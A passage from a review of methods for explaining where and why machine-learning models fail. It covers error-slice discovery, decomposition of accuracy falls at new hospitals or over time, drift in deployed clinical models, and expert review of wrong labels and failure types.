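Halimi and colleagues use the Fourier transform instead of embeddings. It breaks an image down into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. They record the average strength of the patterns at each level, which gives a profile that changes with sharpness and sensor noise. They then cluster images whose profiles have similar shapes and combine all clusters of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

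One study trained models for three lung conditions on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three collections from elsewhere. Performance varied more between the study's clusters of images than between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions. For fluid around the lungs in one collection, the area under the curve was 0.645 in the worst cluster, compared with 0.835 overall. When the same images were grouped by age, sex or view, it ranged from 0.824 to 0.863.

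That worst group seems to be the outliers, since their reported result is also 0.19 below the overall figure. If so, it combines images that are unusual in different ways, and nobody could describe it as one kind of X-ray. The outliers did worse than average in seven of the nine combinations of condition and collection, but better in the other two. Unusual images are therefore a reason for caution, though not all of them are hard for the model.

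The study also doesn't test its main argument directly. It compares the method with metadata groups and two outlier detectors, but not with Domino or another method that clusters embeddings. The spectral clustering needs no labels, but measuring which clusters have more errors requires them. The researchers found no obvious visual or demographic difference that explained the results, so a developer would have a list of suspect images but no readable explanation of what was wrong with them.

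### Descriptions written by language models

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write fuller descriptions than a matching phrase. It examines object detectors, which find things such as cars in photographs, and clusters their false positives and false negatives by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. For each error, a model that can read images answers a fixed set of questions about the scene, such as what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the object. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, generates up to ten follow-up questions and writes an explanation. It then summarises the explanations for the whole slice, leaving out those least like the rest.

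Six experts in driver-assistance systems rated the slice explanations. In 65% of ratings they agreed that the explanation was correct, in 21% they were neutral and in 14% they disagreed. Two of them said the explanations could be superficial. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog, or that the detector had found only part of it.

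The method doesn't test the language models' explanations on the detector. GPT-3.5 is told that an error has occurred and asked for the most likely reason, so it will produce one even when the evidence is poor. The experts' ratings therefore measure whether the reasons seemed right to them. Yan and colleagues found that retraining a person detector on images matching the slice descriptions raised its average precision from 0.754 to 0.785, while extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The descriptions were good enough to find useful training images, but this doesn't confirm the causes given in them.

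VISLIX also lets users test their own ideas, but the test can mislead them. One expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had five false positives and eight false negatives, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. However, the search covers only descriptions of errors, and the system adds correct detections only if they look similar enough to those errors. Correctly detected cars in other snowy scenes could therefore be missing, which would make snow seem to hurt detection more than it did.

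In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object more generally to descriptions from outside models, because those models are not connected to how the audited model makes its predictions. For a group of women a classifier had misclassified as men, Domino returned the word "man" and another method returned "native". Konforti and colleagues instead use models that first predict a set of concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their method changes each predicted concept to see how much the change affects the outcome, and groups errors that involve similar concept predictions.

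In a task that separates landbirds from waterbirds, this method gave a more specific explanation for errors than the background of the photo. The model misclassified one group of landbirds photographed on water partly because it wrongly classified them as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The method needs reliable concept labels and a model built around them, so a hospital could not apply it directly to most existing image classifiers.

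### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Users' ratings of slices don measure whether they learn anything true from them. In a user study of *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred it to an older version on each of four criteria, including how useful its slices were. The study did not test whether the participants' beliefs about the model's failures were correct.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could correctly describe where a model fails by looking at groups of cases. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. The groups came from one of two methods, Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model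 did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's usual accuracy for that object.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
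| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a team that acted on a wrong description could spend months collecting images it didn't need.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods select for errors. If a model misses 20 of 200 trains in the snow, a slice containing only those 20 will look coherent, even though the model finds 90% of trains in the snow.

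The students also interpreted the same photographs differently. The three who saw each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed for 30%. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often, but they could also share a mistaken assumption. Checking the description against new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did, is a better safeguard than agreement.

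### From a group to one patient

Even a correct description of a group may not explain an error on one of its members. For example, models are known to do worse on photographs of landbirds on water, but the model in Konforti and colleagues' study classified about 80% of them correctly. The water therefore can't be the whole explanation for the errors it did make on these photographs.

Some errors in a weak group would have happened anyway, as with the planted concepts in the animal pictures. In the earlier example, the ward model was wrong about 20 of 200 patients without a lactate result and 29 of 800 patients with one. Even if the missing test made no difference, we would expect about 7 errors among the 200 patients, based on the second group's error rate. We can't tell from these figures which patients those were.

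A slice can also have a high error rate because its patients' outcomes are especially uncertain, even if the model has no fault. As with the leaves of an error tree, a developer should compare the slice's error rate with the rate expected from the model's scores.

A model's error on a patient may also have a real, repairable cause that affects too few people to form a cluster. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that slice discovery depends on which cases the evaluation data cover, and that statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in those data. If only two patients in the test set have a certain blood disorder, the model could be wrong about both without any method finding a slice. A doctor who reads their records might still see what they have in common.

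## Explaining why accuracy falls at a new site or over time

Error slices describe where a model fails within one dataset. A model that worked at one hospital may also do worse at another, and explaining the drop requires identifying which difference between the hospitals is responsible. Similarly, when a model gets worse over several years at one hospital, explaining the decline requires identifying which change over that time is responsible.

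### Two causes of the same fall

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it later receives. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same inputs still have the same outcomes on average. In an outcome shift, also called concept shift, the average outcome changes for patients with the same inputs.

Suppose a simple model predicts that every patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days and that nobody else will. Two other hospitals adopt it. One is a heart centre, and the other sends nurses to visit heart-failure patients at home.

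| | Home hospital | Heart centre | Hospital with nurse visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without heart failure | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, returned | 70 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Patients with heart failure | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, returned | 180 (60%) | 360 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
| Correct predictions | 810 (81%) | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |

Accuracy falls by 9 percentage points at both hospitals. At the hospital where nurses visit patients, the model relies on a return rate that no longer holds. Retraining it on local records would raise accuracy to 84%, but it would then predict that nobody returns, which shows that accuracy is a crude measure. At the heart centre, accuracy falls because more of the patients have outcomes that are hard to predict. Retraining would change nothing there, because most heart-failure patients still return. The model needs more information about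 these patients. For example, a blood test that divided the 600 heart-failure patients into 300 with a 90% return rate and 300 with a 30% rate would also raise accuracy to 84%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* illustrates the effects of changing both the outcome definition and the patient mix. The model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 for the definition of sepsis it was trained on, but did less well with other definitions, which label some of the same patients differently. It also ranked patients less well on the wards than in the emergency department, and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk. A change in patient mix may also explain a modest fall in accuracy in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*. That study's model for predicting death after surgery was trained on inpatients and outpatients,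 but the hospital then used it for inpatients.

Measuring how much the data have changed does not explain why accuracy fell. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier at two outside sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but performance fell substantially at only one site.

### Splitting a fall when both things change

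Suppose a third hospital is a heart centre that also sends nurses. It has 400 patients without heart failure and 600 with it, and 30% of those 600 return. The model is right about 540 of the 1,000 patients, so accuracy falls by 27 points, from 81% to 54%.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split such a fall into three terms. Outcomes at two hospitals can only be compared for kinds of patient that both hospitals have, so the method constructs a shared patient mix, *S*, that gives most weight to patients common at both. If *P* is the home hospital and *Q* the new one, the increase in average loss is

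$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\bigr)$$

Here *R*<sub>*P*</sub>(*x*) is the average loss at the home hospital for patients with inputs *x*, and *R*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*) is the same at the new hospital. To estimate the shared mix, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess from a patient's inputs which hospital the patient came from. Patients it cannot place confidently get the most weight. In the example, 44% of the shared mix has heart failure, and the calculation goes through four steps:

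| Patient mix | Return rates | Accuracy | Fall from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | Home hospital | 81.0% | |
| Shared | Home hospital | 76.8% | 4.2 points |
| Shared | New hospital | 63.6% | 13.2 points |
| New hospital | New hospital | 54.0% | 9.6 points |

Accuracy can fall at a new site or over time because more of the cases are hard ones of a kind the training data already covered. A developer may be able to reduce this fall by giving those cases more weight in training. Accuracy can also fall because patients similar to those in the training data now have different outcomes, in which case the developer may need new labels or an input the model lacks. If the fall comes from patients who were rare or absent in the training data, the developer may need to collect data on them.

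Cai and colleagues tried this on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They knew the cause of each fall in accuracy in advance.

| Training data | Used on | Accuracy there | Repair suggested by the split | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 61% | Add education as an input | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 66% | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
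| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 69% | Reweight the existing data | 80% |

The West Virginia model was 70% accurate in West Virginia. The split attributed much of its drop in accuracy in Maryland to different outcomes among people with the same recorded features, but it did not show that education was the reason. An analyst would have to suspect that these people differed between the states in some unrecorded way.

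The method can also explain why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier trained to produce similar internal features for old and new images. This training reduced the loss from changes in the mix of features but increased the loss from changes in what the features meant, and the classifier did no better overall.

### Dividing the fall among parts of a causal graph

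*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a fall in accuracy among more than two causes. The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph breaks the data down into mechanisms that can change separately, such as the age distribution of the patients or the way vital signs depend on age. For every combination of mechanisms, the method reweights cases from the home hospital to estimate how the model would perform if only those mechanisms had changed.

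Each mechanism's share of the fall is its Shapley value. In the example, the change in patient mix lowers accuracy by 9 points if it comes first (from 81% to 72%) and by 18 if it comes second (from 72% to 54%), so its share is the average, 13.5 points. The same figures hold for the nurse visits, which account for the other 13.5 points.

The graph matters because one change can look like two. Suppose a model predicts infection from body temperature, and infections are more common at the new hospital but cause fever just as often. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls this a label shift. More patients now have a fever, and a patient with a fever is more likely to be infected, so a method that splits the fall in accuracy between inputs and outcomes would attribute part of it to each. If the graph has an arrow from infection to temperature, Zhang and colleagues'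 method would attribute the whole fall to the infection rate. They also show that a change in an outcome that affects the input can produce exactly the same fall as a change in an input that affects the outcome. Someone has to supply the direction of the arrow, because observational data generally can't reveal it.

One test of the method used a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model was trained on patients from four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Many older patients were removed from the Midwestern data to create a known fault. The Brier score, which is the average squared loss, rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that rise (29.5%) to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6%, so the attribution was at least roughly the right size. This worked better than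 retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on the merged data.

### Naming the features responsible

A hospital that learns that its patient mix is to blame will want to know which features matter. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, begin with a split much like the others and then rank the features within each part, without needing a causal graph. They separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the remaining features, such as diagnoses. For any group of features *s*, they work out how performance would have changed if only those features had shifted, and compare this with the actual change. For shifts in the patients' features, the score is

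$$v(s) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta_s(W)-\Delta(W))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(W)^2\bigr]}$$

*W* stands for a patient's baseline variables, Δ(*W*) is the actual change in loss from this part of the shift among patients with those variables, and Δ<sub>*s*</sub>(*W*) is the change that the features in *s* would produce. The average is over patients at the new site. A score of 1 means that the features explain the change perfectly. Suppose a site has equal numbers of old and young patients, and accuracy fell by 10 points among the old and stayed the same among the young. A feature that would have produced a 10-point fall among the young and none among the old accounts for the average fall exactly, but its score is −1. A second formula of the same form covers shifts in outcomes, and Shapley values turn the scores for sets of features into one number per feature.

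Feng and colleagues applied this to a readmission model at a large safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. The model was trained on the general patient population and was 70% accurate for that population but 53% accurate for patients with heart failure. The data included 3,750 observations from each population. The drop was mainly due to differences in patient mix. A standard comparison of averages found that nearly every feature had changed, which did little to narrow down the cause. The new method ranked "drug-induced or toxic-related condition" and "mental and substance use disorder in remission" highest, and most other features contributed little or nothing. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

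The confidence intervals left it unclear which of the two diagnoses mattered more. It is also unclear whether the model handled these patients badly or their outcomes were harder to predict, as at the invented heart centre. Either would appear as a fall in accuracy due to patient mix, but retraining would help only in the first case.

In the second case, a neural network predicted whether people had public health insurance. It was 84% accurate in Nebraska, where it was trained, and 66% accurate in Louisiana. This time the main cause was a shift in outcomes. Annual income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

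These methods can disagree even about the averages. For the invented heart centre with nurse visits, they would divide the 27-point fall as follows:

| Method | Patient mix | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 9.0 | 18.0 |

Feng and colleagues change the patient mix first and then measure the outcome shift among the new hospital's patients. All three answers are correct by their own definitions, but they differ because the two changes compound each other. Nurse visits reduce the model's accuracy more where more patients have heart failure. A claim that "outcomes caused two thirds of the fall" therefore depends partly on the method.

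### Which patients lose the most

The average change in accuracy can hide a large fall in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that looks for such groups and then for the features responsible for the fall. SHIFT compares two datasets, unlike slice discovery.

The user first chooses the smallest group worth considering, such as 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable fall, such as 5 points. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses. The first is that covariate shift has not caused a larger fall in any group of at least that size, and the second is the same for outcome shift. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether the fall is real, which guards against chance differences, as with error trees.

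If SHIFT rejects either hypothesis, it tests possible explanations. For each feature or small set of features, the null hypothesis is that a shift in those features alone explains the fall in every group, to within the chosen tolerance. If SHIFT cannot reject this hypothesis, those features become a candidate explanation. A small dataset can produce a long list of candidates because the tests lack the power to rule them out.

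The group tests can also miss real problems. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, SHIFT detected a harmful covariate shift in 94% of datasets but a harmful outcome shift in only 56%. The best rival methods detected these shifts in 46% and 26% of datasets, respectively.

Singh and colleagues then examined a readmission model that had moved from an academic hospital (7,468 cases) to a safety-net hospital (6,515 cases). Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8% of the new patients. The top candidate for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. This suggested that the feature's definition had changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, without retraining the model, SHIFT no longer detected a significant fall due to covariate shift.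 Finding and repairing the fault is stronger evidence than a plausible ranking of features.

They also studied insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, with different samples and a new model. SHIFT found that demographic features could explain the falls in accuracy due to both kinds of shift, whereas Feng and colleagues had ranked income first. The two results may not conflict, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which their method could not rank. SHIFT also tested five broad groups of features instead of 34 separate ones.

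Updating the model only for the affected group and only with demographic features raised the area under the ROC curve in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for everyone on all features raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the narrower update is uncertain.

### What the methods assume

Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, and that the researchers have observed them all. The census model without education would break this assumption. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables and hidden confounders make outcome shifts common in tabular data, which includes most patient records. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues offer estimates that remain accurate when some of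 the underlying statistical models are wrong, but the user still has to supply the causal model. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues avoid a full graph by guessing what a shift in a few features would look like, though SHIFT tests whether the guess fits.

The two populations must also overlap. Suppose 3 in 1,000 patients at the home hospital are on dialysis, and 300 in 1,000 at the new one. Reweighting the home patients to resemble the new ones makes each of those three count about 100 times, so one unusual patient could change the result. If the home hospital had no dialysis patients, its data could not show how the model would have performed on them there. Cai and colleagues' shared mix reduces this problem by comparing outcomes mainly where the hospitals overlap. The third term covers the remaining patients, and there the method can't separate the effect of unfamiliar patients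 from the effect of changed outcomes.

All four methods need enough outcomes from both sites. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended Zhang and colleagues' approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. The table shows how much each mechanism contributed to the fall in overlap between the model's outlines and the annotators'.

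| Experiment | Due to annotators | Due to scans |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one annotator, test on others | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Train at three centres, test at a fourth | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the method attributed the larger share to the expected cause, but every estimate is smaller than its spread. Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on synthetic data where the true shares are known.

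### Models in routine use

Recent studies of models in use, or in simulated use, have mostly relied on simpler comparisons. Whether a model's performance falls can depend on how it is measured. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.0%, and its ranking of patients also improved. But its error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, because its probabilities became less well calibrated. Retraining every six months reduced the average error to 4.02 beds.

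*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studies a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people. The score estimates the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and veterans in the top 10% count as high risk.

| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
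| Hospitalised or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The lower positive predictive value and a slightly higher false positive rate meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose distributions had changed markedly, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory tests. They suspected that these inputs contributed to the decline, but retraining the model without them did not reduce it.

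The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the positive predictive value fell mainly because fewer veterans went to hospital or died. In both years, the score flagged about 10% of veterans and caught about 48% of those who had one of these outcomes. With those percentages fixed, a drop in the event rate from 3.8% to 3.0% lowers the positive predictive value from about 18% to about 14%, which accounts for nearly the whole fall. The average predicted risk did not change even though fewer veterans had the outcome. This points to an outcome shift during the pandemic, when some people may have avoided hospitals. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so this remains an inference. If it is right, adjusting the predicted risks wouldn't help as long as the system flags a fixed 10%, because the same people would still be ranked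 highest.

Data can also arrive late or not at all. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models for 18 to 24 months without changing them. One predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, like the model on the invented ward. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.71 after the first six months of use. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too extreme. The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.42) and late data (−0.35) than with changes in patient demographics (−0.05).

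Kopanitsa presents these results as associations, not a causal decomposition. Each model has about two years of monthly figures, which makes it hard to separate the effects of problems that grew over the same period. A hospital could test whether missing data worsened calibration by filling in the missing values in old records once the late results had arrived, then scoring the same patients again. If calibration recovered, the missing data would be the likely cause. The hospital in the study could see gaps in its data immediately, but it had to wait for outcomes before it could measure calibration. For one of the four models, a diagnostic tool used in outpatient clinics, confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks.

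## Expert review of errors: faulty models, wrong labels and missing information

Most of the methods described so far assume that the recorded outcome is correct. A person reviewing an error can check the outcome against the patient's file, and can find problems that an algorithm with only the inputs and labels can't detect. On the invented ward, one of the model's 27 false positives may turn out to have gone to intensive care at another hospital, so that the label is wrong. The missed patient's file may contain a handwritten note that he was confused at lunchtime, which the model never received. Doctors who review his two o'clock measurements may also disagree about whether he needed closer watching.

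### Wrong labels in a cancer registry

Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, tested a language model that reads hospital notes to determine whether and when a patient's lung cancer came back after surgery. The model classified each month with notes as a recurrence, a suspicious finding or no recurrence, and quoted the text it relied on. The researchers took their labels from cancer registries, which staff maintain by hand. In two runs, one on inpatient progress reports and one on summaries of clinic visits, 134 of 29,788 predictions were false positives according to the registry.

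A computer scientist looked up the model's quotation for each of the 134 cases, and a trained analyst confirmed the findings. They classed 38 cases as clear model errors. A thoracic radiologist reviewed the other 96, using all the available scans, or the full medical history if there were no scans.

| Conclusion of the review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The registry was wrong | 64 | 47.8% |
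| The model was wrong | 38 | 28.4% |
| The study's design was responsible | 32 | 23.9% |

The most common fault among the 38 model errors was attaching an event to the wrong date. The model reported a confirmed recurrence from merely suspicious findings in only two cases. The boundary between the last two rows is partly a matter of judgement. Hoelzle and colleagues attributed 17 of the 32 design cases to "domain knowledge boundaries", but a hospital considering buying the system might well count missing medical knowledge as a fault in the model.

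With the corrected labels, the model's F1 score for detecting recurrence, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 72.9% to 84.6% on the progress reports. Some of this gain arises because nobody reviewed the cases on which the model and the registry agreed, so the corrected score is probably too high. Suppose the registry had missed ten recurrences and the model found six of them. Reviewing the false positives would turn those six into true positives, but the other four would still count as true negatives.

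The 39 false negatives were checked less thoroughly. The analyst and the computer scientist read the notes, but nobody reviewed the scans, so they were unlikely to discover a recurrence that the registry had recorded by mistake. They attributed 15 cases to the model, 16 to evidence missing from the type of note it had read, and eight to the instructions or other design choices. In 22 of the 39 cases, the model had at least marked the finding as suspicious.

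### How many apparent errors are label errors

The proportion of false positives that come from wrong labels varies a great deal with the source of the labels. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the labels came from general practitioners who graded photographs of the retina. An ophthalmologist relabelled 328 of the model's false positives blind and agreed with the model on 306 of them (93%). The researchers had chosen photographs that the general practitioners graded as mild disease, so the figure doesn't apply to all false positives. *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, which studied a rare bone marrow cancer, found only five patients with the disease among the false positives that its researchers checked by hand. Some of the five received the diagnosis after the researchers extracted the data,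 and others had a missing or incorrect code. When about 6 in 10,000 people have a disease, most false positives will be the model's errors even if the records are poor.

In *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023) used LIME explanations with a model that identifies reports of medical-device problems involving health information technology. The model made four errors on 741 test reports, all false positives.

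| Words with high LIME weights | What the report was about | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "handpiece" | Not an information technology problem | Model error |
| "images", "system" | A communication fault that mixed up images | Wrong label |
| "machine", "images", "ultrasound" | A system that froze while acquiring images | Wrong label |
| "numbers", "34", "various" | A container for medication | Model error |

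The researchers had to read the reports to learn that two of the answers were right, because they couldn't tell from the words alone. The wrong labels are not very surprising, since experts had marked 1,857 reports as related to information technology and the researchers seem to have treated the other 513,183 from the same period as unrelated by default.

Language models now help to produce labels as well. GPT-4 extracted the data for the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had a newer model recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the original. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In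 one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question asked for a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed cases, each taking different cases. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones, so their apparent errors fell by at least two fifths. Much of any effort to explain those errors would have gone into mistakes in the answer key. The wrong answers also made training less effective. A small model trained on the original answers got 38.4% of the physicians' 50 cases right, while an identical model trained on the new ones got 51.9%.

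Reviewing disputed cases finds wrong labels efficiently, but measuring how common they are requires checking a random sample that includes cases on which the model and the label agree. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of Japanese case reports, checked such a sample of 200 test cases and found that 8 (4%) needed corrections, most of them minor.

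### Information the model never had

At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, radiologists read short written requests for ultrasound scans and give each one a priority, so that urgent patients can take cancelled appointments. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, trained language models to predict this priority on a scale from 1 to 5. They also asked a radiologist to prioritize all 204 test requests again, using only the text given to the models.

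The radiologist reproduced the original priorities no better than the best model did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.221 for the radiologist and 0.254 for the model. With 204 requests, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The model was wrong by more than one level on 39 requests, too high on 25 and too low on 14. It most often confused levels 2 and 3, which the radiologist also found hard to tell apart. The model and the radiologist were never both wrong by more than one level in opposite directions on the same request.

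When an expert with the same inputs as the model makes similar errors, the cause probably lies in the inputs or the labels. Masayoshi and colleagues point out that the original radiologists may have known things that weren't in the text, such as how many patients were waiting, which equipment was free or what the referring doctor had told them directly. But they may also have been inconsistent, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the exercise with that day's waiting list attached to each request would help. If missing information was the problem, the second reading should then move closer to the first.

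SHAP was hard to interpret here because the same word could have very different values in different requests, and words that appeared in every request were assigned some of the importance. The researchers adjusted the calculation to reduce this. They presented three cases they found informative, but only one is an error by their own definition. In that case the label was 3 and the model predicted 4.07. The request mentioned a suspected false aneurysm after a rupture, and SHAP showed that those words had raised the score. Explaining why they were misleading required knowledge of how the hospital works. The researchers judged that the patient was stable and the surgery scheduled, because a doctor with an urgent case would be unlikely to request a scan from the radiology department.

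Sometimes researchers know what information a model lacked because they withheld it. Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, gave GPT-5 four brain images per patient from a type of MRI scan on which a fresh stroke looks bright. It recognised all 110 strokes but also reported a stroke in 18 of 110 patients who had not had one. Artefacts can look bright too, so radiologists normally also check a second type of image, called the ADC map. GPT-5 did not have this map, although the experts who set the labels did. Running the 18 cases again with the map would show how many of the errors its absence had caused.

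### Sorting failures into types

Reviewers who read many errors often sort them into types. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), the largest such exercise covered here, tested seven publicly available AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 32 real cases. Doctors chose each case because it contained something likely to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns. Most were orthopaedic cases with an X-ray. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers against what had actually happened to the patient and wrote a note on each failure. A panel of 19 physicians then reviewed the cases and grades. Only 47 answers (21%) passed, and all seven systems failed 11 of the cases.

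From the surgeon's notes, Sharma and colleagues derived 18 types of failure in five families:

| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | 5 | The system finds one fracture and misses another in the same picture |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 6 | It recommends surgery when the patient needs conservative care |
| Using the patient's history | 2 | It follows a misleading history and misreads the image to fit |
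| Consistency | 4 | It answers the same case differently on different dates |
| Question format | 1 | It passes a case as a multiple-choice question but fails it as an open one, or the reverse |

Some of these types only restate the error. "Wrong diagnosis", one of the 18, gives a developer no information about the cause of a failure. Others suggest a cause. In the type for missed injuries, "the first finding ends the search", which would explain why a system overlooked a broken kneecap after reporting a broken thigh bone. But the second fracture may have been too faint for the system to detect. A researcher could cover the first fracture and run the system again. If the system now found the second fracture, the first had probably kept the system from finding it.

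The question-format type comes closest to an experiment. Six scenarios appeared in both open and multiple-choice formats, giving 42 pairs of verdicts, of which 16 differed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that format has a real effect. However, each system answered each version only once, and some systems in the same study gave different answers to an identical case on different dates, so some of the 16 differences would probably have occurred without a change of format. The differences were also fairly balanced in direction, with 10 cases where a system passed only the open version and 6 where it passed only the multiple-choice one.

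The catalogue lists examples of each type but not the number of failures in each, and Sharma and colleagues give no figure for how consistently different people would assign the types. Outsiders can't easily reclassify the failures, because 28 of the 32 cases remain unpublished to keep them useful as a test.

Gökçen and colleagues are more careful about what their categories mean. They sorted GPT-5's 18 false positives into four overlapping groups, such as misread artefacts and chronic damage mistaken for a new stroke, and state that the labels "do not imply a causal mechanism". In the most common group, 14 of the 18 reports, GPT-5 used the term "restricted diffusion", which a radiologist should use only after checking the ADC map. This wording may not explain the errors, because the researchers coded only the false positives and the term may be just as common in the 110 correct reports of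 a stroke.

### Adding and removing a suspected cause

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) goes further by changing the suspected cause of an error and observing the effect. The method applies to language models that solve problems in mathematics, logic and computer code. It first groups similar problems. For each problem the model got wrong, a language model compares the written reasoning with a correct solution, finds where they diverge and describes the likely weakness in general terms. Yang calls each description a failure mode and keeps five per group.

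The method then adds failure modes to problems the model solved and removes or simplifies them in problems it failed. If a change alters the correct answer, the method works out the new one. It measures how often the model is right with different combinations of the five modes, and the Shapley calculation turns these results into one number per mode. In one group of school mathematics problems, calculating an area had the largest effect, at 0.37. In a group of programming problems with loops, a variable that the program updates unconditionally had the largest effect, at 0.27.

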